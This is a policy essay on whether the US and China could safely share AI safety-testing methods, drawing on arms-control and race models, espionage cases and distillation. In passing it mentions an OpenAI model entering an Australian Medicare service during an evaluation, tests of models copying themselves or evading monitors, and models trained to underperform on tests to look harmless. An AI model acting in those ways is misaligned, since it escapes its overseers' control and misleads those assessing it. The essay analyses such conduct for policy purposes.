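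The two kinds of ability overlap more than this suggests. A model needs hacking skills to break into someone else's server and copy itself there. The OpenAI model that entered the Australian Medicare service did so during a training and evaluation exercise. Guest and Williams see a similar problem with METR, an American organization that tests AI models. Its methods for judging whether a model could copy itself and keep running without help might help anyone build a more independent AI agent, including people who care little about safety.

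Even with tests of escape, a result can be more sensitive than a method. Chinese testers could safely explain how they check whether a model evades its monitors. But if they disclosed which situations led a particular Chinese model to evade them, an American agency could try to recreate those situations.

Some methods also imply that a country has a very capable model. Suppose a Chinese tester advises the Americans to let a hacking test run for two weeks, because the strongest models reach the difficult part only after ten days. If no publicly known model can work usefully for that long, the Americans will suspect that she has seen one that can, even though she hasn't mentioned a model or a score. Guest and Williams warn more generally that sharing a finding that matters only for systems above a certain level suggests that the sharer has such a system. Similarly, a method that suits only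 one design of model suggests that the country uses that design.

Her advice is weaker evidence if she could have reached it some other way. Careful testers prepare for next year's models, so she may have got the two weeks from a trend or a published paper. A specific figure like "ten days" sounds more like experience than "allow for models that can work for weeks", which could come from anybody. Much good advice has no such implication because it applies to both strong and weak models. For example, every tester should check that the test questions have not appeared in the model's training data.

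### Four risks and four areas

Bucknall and colleagues compared evaluations with three other areas in which rivals might cooperate on AI safety, and considered four risks. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It could expose secrets about another strategic technology. For example, two countries that jointly estimated what AI hackers could do to a power grid would have to discuss how the grid works. Cooperation could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

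| Area | Example | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a claim about how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors might learn about a data center's security, or a rival might build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Either side might bend the standard to suit its own interests |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | Either side might use it to build harmful systems |
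| Evaluations | Developing tests for dangerous abilities | Elicitation techniques and sensitive knowledge might spread |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification mostly confirms a claim one side has already made, and protocols mostly record what both sides already know. An evaluation has to produce new information, and designing one for a dangerous ability may require secret knowledge of weapons or networks.

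They do not expect evaluations to advance AI much directly, because measuring a model does not improve it, though developers may compete to beat a hard test. They worry more about elicitation techniques and about measurement itself, since a country trying to build a model for cyberattacks would benefit from a reliable way to track its progress. If the two sides ran tests together, each might also need privileged access to the other's models and testing systems, which someone could use to tamper with them. Delegates who only compared written methods would avoid this risk.

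The ranking is the authors' judgment, not based on a count of past leaks. They did not aim to study the benefits of each area, and they say that rivals need not avoid the two harder areas. They think some work on testing is fairly safe, including tests for false or biased content and research into what test scores show. They also see little danger in sharing software for running tests, or in jointly evaluating the systems that monitor AI models.

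Bessent's "best practices" could be either protocols or evaluations. A rule that an outside team must test every model before release is a protocol, and one of the safest things to discuss. The instructions the team gives the model are part of an evaluation. So a government cannot use the ranking to decide whether to discuss testing until it has decided how much detail its delegates will give.

### The case for starting with testing

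One of the 22 authors was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. About a year later, on the eve of Trump's talks with Xi in Beijing, he proposed in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) that the two governments begin with testing for extreme risks. He compares such tests to the crash tests cars undergo before sale, but notes that AI tests are immature and mostly unstandardized in both countries. Models also change after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities. He thinks dialogue could spread good practice faster.

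This doesn't contradict the earlier paper, which covered the risks of cooperating but not the benefits. Singer also excludes some of the most sensitive material. He would let the two sides discuss how to organize red teams, but not explain how they try to prompt models into disclosing sensitive data or share the specialist knowledge they feed into models in dual-use fields such as biology.

Experts may find it hard to keep to the limit on prompts in conversation. A red team spends much of its time thinking up prompts, so an expert who describes his team's work will soon want to give an example. He can safely say how many people are on the team, whether they are independent of the developer, how long they have to test and who has to act on their findings. If a Chinese counterpart asks which approach worked best, he should decline to answer.

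Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, also want testing methods and red teaming to be central to the talks. They would start with three groups of risks: cyberattacks, the creation or use of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. The limits they propose are mainly political. They would keep export controls and Chinese access to the latest American models off the agenda, and would not press China to give up open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

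One proposal is for each side to share its methods in parallel, without making its own testing depend on what the other does. A delegate who does not have to match an offer can more easily hold back a sensitive detail. But nothing would oblige the Chinese side to share as much as it received.

Two features of their proposal could increase what a rival learns. First, it lists offensive cyber abilities at the top, and tests of these are among those Guest and Williams would rather not share. Second, it calls for regular updates. If American testers reported in March, and again in June, that they had added harder problems, the Chinese side could estimate the pace of American progress even if neither update revealed much by itself. Adding Singer's limits would make the proposal safer.

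### How much is already public?

Both countries publish a good deal about testing, so delegates can discuss much of it without telling their listeners anything new. When American companies release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, which describes their safety tests and gives many of the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published safety frameworks, which are rules for managing risks as models become more capable. Bucknall and colleagues report that 13 more developers agreed to publish their own by the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

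Governments have published methods and results too. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes, both since renamed, issued a joint report on their tests of OpenAI's o1 model. Britain's institute offers Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free, and a foundation in Singapore offers a similar tool called Project Moonshot. A Chinese laboratory can therefore learn a fair amount, without attending any talks, about how Western governments test models.

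The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Its July 2025 report covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and models that copy themselves. Singer says that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the lab's results similar to Anthropic's. If so, testers in the two countries had reached similar findings separately, and neither side would gain much from hearing the other's general approach. But this is one executive's impression, and different methods can produce similar results.

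Chinese models are easier to test from outside than American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open source, so American testers can download them and use their own best elicitation methods. Chinese testers cannot do this with the most restricted American models. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, but it did not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave access through a defensive project that had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July. None of the project's original members was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing therefore knew roughly what Mythos could do but could not test it. If both sides exchanged full results for their existing models, China would probably learn more than the United States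 would.

Published reports are incomplete because companies decide what to include, and a company's best internal model may be well ahead of the one it describes. The information most worth protecting is therefore the newest elicitation techniques, the tasks that testers keep private and the results for unreleased models. Officials should also be careful about confirming public information. A Chinese analyst may have read about 30 hacking tests without knowing which ones the American government trusts, and a delegate who names one helps the analyst narrow the list.

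### One cyber test at three levels of detail

An American delegate might describe a test of whether a model can break into computer networks. At the lowest level of detail, he would say that a team independent of the developer lets the model attack simulated company networks before release, and that the developer must delay the release if the model does too well. His listeners would gain very little, because published safety frameworks describe similar procedures. They could still compare his account with their own practice and ask, for example, who decides what counts as "too well".

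He could also explain the test's design. Suppose it has 20 simulated networks, graded by how long a skilled person would need to break in, from one hour to two weeks. The model gets ten attempts at each network, and one success is enough. Chinese testers could then build a similar test and compare scores, which would make the exchange much more useful. They would also have a better way to measure their own progress toward a model that can attack effectively.

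They could also interpret American scores better. Suppose an American company has announced that its model broke into 18 of the 20 networks in this test. A model that succeeds in only a fifth of its attempts would be expected to get about this score. Its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it would fail to break into roughly two networks in 20. (This assumes that the networks are equally hard for the model and that one failure does not make the next more likely.) A Chinese analyst who had thought the model almost always succeeds would learn that most of its attempts fail, so in this case the extra detail would make American AI look less dangerous.

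At the highest level of detail, the delegate hands over the simulated networks, the testers' tools and instructions, records of successful attacks and the scores of an unreleased model. Suppose that model broke into three of the 20 networks with plain instructions and 11 with the testers' tools. Chinese engineers with a comparable model might get much of the same improvement by copying the tools, without training a better model, which would be proliferation. They would also learn from the scores how capable the unreleased model was, and if the simulated networks resembled real American ones, they might learn where to attack.

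The Americans would also damage their own test. A Chinese company could train its model on the 20 networks, and a high score would then show only that the model had seen the answers. A company could also train a model to do badly on them to appear harmless. If the material spread further, the test would become unreliable for American models too.

The middle level offers the best chance of a useful exchange, and the two sides could reduce its risks by choosing what they test. They might both run a set of published hacking puzzles on a model that anyone can download, then compare how they counted attempts and graded difficulty. Neither would have to mention a secret model. But if one side's score was much higher, that might be because its testers were better at elicitation, and they would have to decide whether to explain their methods.

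## When does a rival's knowledge do harm, and when does it help?

If Chinese officials learn through the talks how strong an unreleased American model is, the United States loses a secret but may not be worse off. Most theory on this question is about weapons in general, and its conclusions depend on whether the danger is an unwanted war, a failed agreement or a reckless race.

### How secrets can cause wars

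In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders go to war instead of finding a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Such a settlement should exist before any war, because war destroys things that both sides value.

In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to get $30 from fighting (half of $100, minus the cost), so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. But if each is certain of victory, each expects $80 from fighting and will accept no less. With these costs, a settlement is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 140% or less. If each puts its chances at 70%, each expects $50 from fighting, and an even split is the only one both would accept. If each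 puts them at 80%, no split is acceptable to both.

Fearon reasons that fully rational leaders with the same facts would reach the same estimate. If both are too confident, each must know something the other does not, and sharing it would make a settlement possible again. This is the basic argument for letting a rival learn something about one's strength.

But each side may bluff or hide its strength, and its rival knows this. In Fearon's model, a statement that requires no sacrifice or risk leaves the rival's demands unchanged, because weak and strong states would both say whatever would get them the best terms. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already told the German ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

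Japan's position before its war with Russia in 1904 was harder still. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. If they could have convinced the Russians of this, they might have won concessions without a war. But the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about its own troops, and revealing the plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work.

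Delegates to the AI talks face both of Japan's problems. An American delegate who says that AI now protects the power grid well may not convince anyone, and if he proves it by explaining how the defense works, he helps a Chinese attacker get around it. Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing. For example, a government that delayed a profitable model because of a danger it had found would give better evidence of its worry than one that only described the danger. Fearon also allows that states can build reputations if they deal with each other often enough in similar circumstances. This is a reason to hold regular meetings, where each side can compare what it heard last year with what has happened since.

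### Enough detail to catch a cheat

The two governments would need more information from each other to limit AI than to discuss it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyzes a state that might arm in secret and another that wants to monitor it. An agreement between them requires monitoring that reveals enough to deter the first state from cheating, but not so much that the second would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

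Suppose China and the United States want to agree not to train AI models to attack power grids. They rank possible inspections by level of detail, from 0 (a written promise) to 10 (free access to every data center). If inspectors can detect cheating only at level 4 or higher, and inspections above level 6 would reveal more than the governments can tolerate, they can choose any level from 4 to 6. If the limit is level 3 instead, no level works, and they will have no agreement even though both would have been better off with one.

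The lower limit depends on how tempting cheating is. Suppose a year of secret work on a forbidden model takes 1 unit of resources and has a 10% chance of success, success is worth 50 units, and the agreement is worth 10. The expected gain from a year of cheating is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The cheat loses the agreement if the model works, because the other side then finds out, or if the work fails and inspectors discover it. If inspectors discover a share *d* of failed attempts, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*). The loss equals the gain when *d* is one-third, so inspectors who catch more than a third of failed attempts can deter cheating.

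If faster research doubled the chance of success to 20%, the expected gain would rise to 9, and inspectors would have to catch about 88% of failed attempts. That might require level 8, more than either side could tolerate. The figures are invented, but the calculation follows Coe and Vaynman's formula, leaving out its small discount for future gains and losses. The calculation suggests that rapid AI progress could prevent an agreement even if trust between the two governments did not fall.

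The upper limit depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring exposed only cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. The trade-off is mild when the banned item is large, slow to build and far from other secrets, but severe when it is small, quick to make and similar to civilian products, because inspectors must then look closely and in many places. They therefore expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships.

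AI models are more like cyber weapons. A data center training a model to attack networks may look much the same as one training a model to write ordinary software. Inspectors who examined the training closely enough to tell the difference would see much of what makes the company competitive. Governments also do not want to give up the civilian uses of a technology to limit the military ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces this dilemma to the fact that almost all technology has both kinds of use.

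Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in Iraq after 1990, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The three cases show that the trade-off mattered in some very large arms races, but not how often it was the decisive obstacle. In a 2026 book, Vaynman also looks at domestic politics and argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to sign an agreement.

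The US–China dialogue has not yet produced any limits to verify, so the lower requirement barely applies. A warning through the incident channel can be useful even if the receiver cannot detect every incident the other side leaves out. The upper requirement already applies, because anything a delegate explains might help an attacker. The two governments can therefore share little detail for now. If they later want binding limits, they will have to reveal more or find devices that confirm compliance without revealing anything else.

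### Two models of a race

Knowing a rival's capabilities might also change how carefully each side works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between zero and a known maximum, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

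Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 thinks its rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. The leader's capability is 1.2 and the follower's is 1.0. If each knows both figures, the follower gives up all precautions to catch up, and the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, the size of its lead, without falling behind. The chance of disaster is 80%. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader's safety level rises to 0.6, which halves the chance of disaster to 40%.

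Knowing both figures can also reduce the danger. If the leader has 1.8 and the follower 0.4, a leader who knows this takes full precautions, because it can see that it will win even with them. Without that knowledge it would run a 10% risk. Learning the truth therefore makes rivals more reckless when they are close and more careful when they are far apart.

Averaged over all possible pairs with these settings, the risk is 42% when the teams know each other's capabilities and 33% when each knows only its own. It is zero when neither team knows even its own capability, because neither can then tell whether cutting corners would help it. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information generally increases the danger, but they note an exception. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, their formulas give a risk of 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.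 So even in this model, rivals are not always safer when they know less about each other.

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, but in real research a weaker team sometimes wins by luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) therefore adds luck by making a team's chance of winning 1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × lead)), where the lead is the team's score minus its rival's and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

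With an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the race is more dangerous when rivals know each other's capabilities if *m* is above about 6, and safer if it is below. This is because close rivals cut corners only if a small lead is likely to win. When luck matters more, they gain little from doing so and soon restore their precautions. Teams that know only their own capabilities restore them more slowly, because much of the risk comes from weak teams that suspect they are behind.

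It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of research and high near the end. In 2023 they warned against hype about language models, citing experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, which may have made the race more decisive. But a lead of a few months may bring very little advantage if the follower can quickly copy the leader's work.

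Several of the models' other assumptions fit AI badly. Both describe a single race with one winner, but American and Chinese companies keep releasing new AI systems, and the lead can change. Both also assume that safety always slows a team down. Guest and Williams give the counterexample of training with human feedback, which makes AI systems easier to control and more useful. A company that is good at this kind of safety work might win because of it.

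The basic version of each model also includes only the winner's precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care and so takes less. This seems closer to AI, where the second-best system could also cause an accident.

The models compare rivals who know each other's capabilities exactly with rivals who know only the range of possibilities. That may be their biggest weakness when applied to the talks, where a leak would usually give one side vague information about the other. Guest and Williams also doubt that developers behave like the coherent, calculating actors in these models. They conclude that fear of a faster race is a weaker reason to prevent leaks than ordinary national security. That seems right, because a rival who learns of a hole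 in a power company's defenses can use it whatever the value of *m*.

### Would information from the talks calm a race?

The effect of a disclosure depends on what the listener believed before. American officials have less reason to hurry if they think China is level with them and learn it is two years behind, and more reason if they think it is two years behind and learn it is level. Guest and Williams worry most about overestimates, because a country that overestimates its rival races in response to progress the rival has not made, but they cannot say whether leaks would make overestimates less common.

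The best-known overestimate is the missile gap of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the Soviet Union had four and the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shared what it really had.

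That may be true of the first few years, but the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so most of the buildup came after it had discovered its mistake. A correction probably works better before a government has built factories and made promises to the public, so the talks would have to correct any overestimate about AI early.

A government could reassure its rival most by revealing that it is further behind than the rival thinks. It has little reason to admit this, because it would lose bargaining power, and the rival would have little reason to believe it, because a state that was secretly catching up would say the same. An accidental remark might be more convincing than an official statement because it seems unplanned, but once negotiators start to reason this way, a clever government will stage such remarks.

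Even accurate information about timing can be dangerous. Fearon's second explanation for war is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a bargain, so its rival has to worry about what it will do once it is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this explanation to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as a greater danger than private information. If Beijing learned that the United States would have a decisive military advantage in a year, an American promise not to abuse that advantage might not reassure Beijing, and China would have a reason to act first.

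A model by the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize, supports this concern. It links preventive war more closely to the estimated time until a rival completes a weapon than to the existence of the program. Delegates reveal nothing new by saying that their country is working on military AI, but they should be much more careful about saying when the technology will be ready.

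### Revealing a capability on purpose

A government can also reveal a capability deliberately to discourage a rival from attacking or competing, since a weapon cannot deter people who do not know it exists. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter any attack but has not yet told anyone about it. But some weapons stop working once a rival learns of them, because they rely on a weakness the rival can fix.

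*Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, argues that a state is more likely to reveal such a capability if it has other ways to do the same job and if the rival would struggle to respond. A state with five methods, each of which would take the rival ten years to block, can reveal one and lose little, but a state with a single method that the rival could block in a week should conceal it. When only one of the two conditions holds, the choice is a matter of judgment.

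Their main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines, which Long describes in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast about the article. In the 1960s the United States kept its tracking methods secret because it had no substitute for them and thought the Soviet navy could easily respond. A spy ring led by the American sailor John Walker revealed the secret to the Soviet Union, which began to keep its missile submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its tracking ability and believed that the Soviet Union would find it very hard to build quieter submarines. American admirals then discussed submarine tracking quite openly in Congress to persuade Moscow that it could not win this competition.

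Long thinks the openness was fairly effective, though he chose the case to illustrate his own argument. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, observes that keeping submarines near home also suited a longstanding Soviet preference for defense. It is therefore hard to tell how much the Soviets were responding to American capabilities, let alone to what the Americans said about them.

Long considers revealing a capability most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival decides to build. If the capability is revealed during a crisis, the rival might back down, fix the weakness it exposes, and return to the dispute two years later. This is one reason to show a capability in routine talks rather than save it for an emergency.

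By these standards, the United States should not reveal a particular software flaw that an AI model has found in Chinese networks, because China could repair it within days. It could more safely reveal a general ability to find such flaws quickly, which no single repair would remove. Holmes points out that a state can show what it can do while hiding how, much as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos without releasing it. But a company made that decision, and companies will often determine what a rival learns about AI, and when, before the government can.

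### Why the leader and the follower protect different secrets

The side that is ahead mainly wants to protect the methods that put it there. It may be happy for its rival to know that it is ahead, especially if the lead is large. In both race models, a follower who sees a wide gap poses little threat, so the leader can be careful. A leader with a narrow lead would rather hide how narrow it is, though its rival may infer this from its silence.

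The follower wants to hide its weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman found in British archives that Britain opposed arms inspections between the world wars partly because inspections would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. Uncertainty can also protect a weaker state. Guest and Williams warn that a rival that had held back for fear of a surprise may take bolder hostile actions once it knows exactly what a country can do.

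Political secrecy adds to the imbalance. Coe and Vaynman compare a country whose press is free and whose relevant sites belong to civilian firms with one whose government controls the press and whose army runs the sites. Inspectors in the second country might learn about its economy, official corruption or dissent in the army, besides what they came to check. China is more like the second country, so the same inspection would probably harm it more.

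China has long made a related argument about nuclear weapons. A country with a small arsenal relies on its enemies not knowing where the weapons are, so equal transparency helps the country with the larger arsenal. Chinese officials have preferred to be open about their intentions, and point to their promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Americans reply that a promise is easy to break and that secrecy makes them plan for the worst.

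The Chinese argument fits some parts of AI better than others. If both governments disclosed how many advanced chips their companies had, the United States would display a strength, while China would reveal how well the export controls were working. But China is already more open than the United States with released models, and if both governments disclosed their best ways of drawing out a model's abilities, the United States would probably give up more.

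If both sides reveal the same things, the exchange may therefore be unfair to one of them. The two governments might do better to trade different information of similar value. For instance, American testers could explain how they organize model testing before release, which is already partly public, and Chinese officials could describe how their ministries would handle a serious AI accident, which Americans know much less about. Neither side would have to reveal the secret it cares about most.

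## What is the counterintelligence objection, and how much would talks add to what spies already learn?

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and blocking a foreign state's collection of secrets. The counterintelligence objection is that talks would give each country's intelligence services access to experts they could not easily reach otherwise, whatever was on the agenda and even if the governments had agreed on a fair trade of information. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised a version of this objection in May 2026, soon after Trump's visit to Beijing. He told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and saw a "likelihood that it would involve intellectual property theft", but he did not say how the theft would happen.

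### What a spy could get from a meeting

The simplest method is elicitation, the intelligence term for drawing information from a person in conversation. A good questioner rarely asks for a secret. He might remark over dinner that American testers apparently get six weeks to examine a new model, and an expert who knows they get nine days will want to correct him. The FBI's public brochure on elicitation lists deliberate false statements among the standard techniques, along with flattery and trading confidences. AI experts may be especially easy to draw out, because few people understand their work and they enjoy meeting someone who does.

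A meeting also helps an intelligence service choose whom to target. The delegation list gives names, but a day of discussion shows which delegate answers the technical questions and which one the others look to before they speak. The service can then try to recruit either of them, or send them an email with a malicious attachment. The recipient is more likely to open it if the email mentions a real conversation from the meeting.

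Chinese intelligence has used professional exchanges to target foreign experts. In 2017 Xu Yanjun, an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. Xu used a false name, claimed to represent a provincial science association and paid the engineer's expenses. He later asked for technical information about aircraft engines. By then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI, and when Xu traveled to Belgium to meet the engineer in 2018, Belgian police arrested him. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022.

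Unofficial dialogues carry an additional risk, because some Chinese institutes have ties to the security services. The best known is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large foreign-policy institute in Beijing. The US government's Open Source Center profiled it in 2011 as an affiliate of the Ministry of State Security, and specialists on Chinese intelligence commonly describe it as one of the ministry's bureaus. American participants have generally known about these ties. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington began a long series of unofficial cybersecurity talks with CICIR in 2009.

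The FBI has accused another institute, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, of a more active role. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, went to Shanghai in 2017 to meet men who said they worked for the academy. He sold his contacts classified documents, and a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2019. According to an FBI affidavit in his case, the ministry's Shanghai bureau used academy employees to spot and assess possible recruits, and its officers used the academy's name as cover.

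Neither case shows that the Chinese scholars in AI dialogues are spies, but an American who talks to a CICIR researcher should assume that the ministry will read a report of the conversation. Sometimes that is useful, because an American who wants China's security officials to take an AI danger seriously has few other ways to reach them.

The objection is strongest when these possibilities combine. For example, an expert might let slip one harmless detail at a workshop, and a researcher might report it. An intelligence officer could then add it to a file that already holds the expert's employer, interests and travel plans, without anyone in the American delegation noticing. The 1999 Cox report, by a committee of the US House of Representatives, raised similar fears about contacts between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories.

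### Who makes the objection

Few named officials have made this case against the AI talks in particular. Blumenthal is unusual in predicting that the channel itself would involve theft. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave a broader warning when he testified to the House Select Committee on China in June 2026. He described a Chinese campaign that combines "cyber espionage, human intelligence, academic collaboration, and commercial investments" (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Academic collaboration is the method he listed that most resembles a track II dialogue. But the hearing was about economic espionage and Chinese influence in American states and cities, so his testimony supports the objection only indirectly.

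Other witnesses and lawmakers at the hearing worried about overreaction. John Yang, who leads the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked Congress to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". He and others feared that broad suspicion of researchers of Chinese descent would itself weaken American security. If the US government excluded experts from its delegations to AI talks because of their ancestry, it would lose some of the people best able to understand what the Chinese side was saying.

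Opinion in Congress does not divide by party. Semafor also quoted Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, who supported a dialogue, and Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, who was open to one but wanted to see the details. In September a group of House Democrats publicly urged the administration to pursue AI diplomacy, according to the title of House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). After the November elections Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, defended continued talks, saying that China's Communist Party doesn't want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026).

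China could sincerely want to prevent rogue AI and still send an intelligence officer to the meeting, so a shared interest in avoiding accidents doesn't answer Blumenthal's objection.

### China's fear of its own experts talking

The Chinese government has acted on the same objection more forcefully than any American critic has proposed. In early 2025 it was telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). The authorities feared that travelers might divulge confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. At that stage officials in technology hubs including Beijing and Shanghai were only issuing warnings, and GZERO Media (2025) noted that there was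 no formal ban.

The controls have since become much stricter. By the summer of 2026, Beijing had reportedly stopped some senior AI engineers from going abroad, partly for fear that Western companies would hire them. Rules that took effect on 15 September let officials block the departure of anyone they suspect of evading controls on exports or technology deals and so endangering Chinese industry, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). At the end of that month, *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reported that the restrictions on top AI experts now covered their spouses and children. It also reported that company founders, managers and leading researchers at firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba needed central government permission even for a short private trip, and that the purpose was to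 stop information from flowing abroad.

China has several motives for these measures, so they do not show how much it fears elicitation in particular. A government worried only about losing talent might also restrict travel, and keeping an engineer's family at home gives him a strong reason to return.

Since August 2023, the Ministry of State Security has also used an account on WeChat, China's main messaging service, to warn citizens about foreign spies. The minister recently urged China to move faster in building a system to control AI's security risks (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The remark was not about contact with foreigners, but it suggests that the ministry responsible for catching spies will also have a say in China's policy on AI risk.

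Five days after the exit rules took effect, Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent in New York. Beijing evidently considers official talks compatible with tight secrecy, probably because it decides who attends. An engineer who needs permission to holiday abroad will also need it to attend a workshop in Geneva, and the authorities can brief him before he leaves. Washington has less control, because American professors and company researchers can usually attend private dialogues without government permission.

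Secrecy can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the United States was trying to build a bomb. An American analyst could likewise learn something from which Chinese engineers have stopped attending foreign AI conferences.

### What leaves American companies without any talks

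The objection matters only to the extent that talks would add to what China can get by other means, such as through employees of US companies. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began taking its documents about three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents contained plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform, and Ding had also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Chinese government, according to Business Today (2026).

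A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called his conduct a "calculated breach of trust". In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood, but Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

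On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution to Google. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) put the fine at $2,500, while Business Today put it at $25,000. In October, while Ding was appealing his conviction, the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions covered five Chinese entities, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

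The Ding case supports the view that talks would add little to what spies already learn. Ding was disorganized, but with a company login he took far more technical detail than a delegate could recite. The case is weaker evidence about what the Chinese state has obtained, because the court found no proof that Ding was working for Beijing, and secrets held by a small company may not have reached the government.

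A second route is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. The developer can collect these answers over the internet through the interface that AI companies sell to ordinary customers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had complained about Chinese firms before the White House made its accusation in April. Kratsios wrote that such copying can produce models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He also warned that the copiers can deliberately remove security protections, according to ASIS International.

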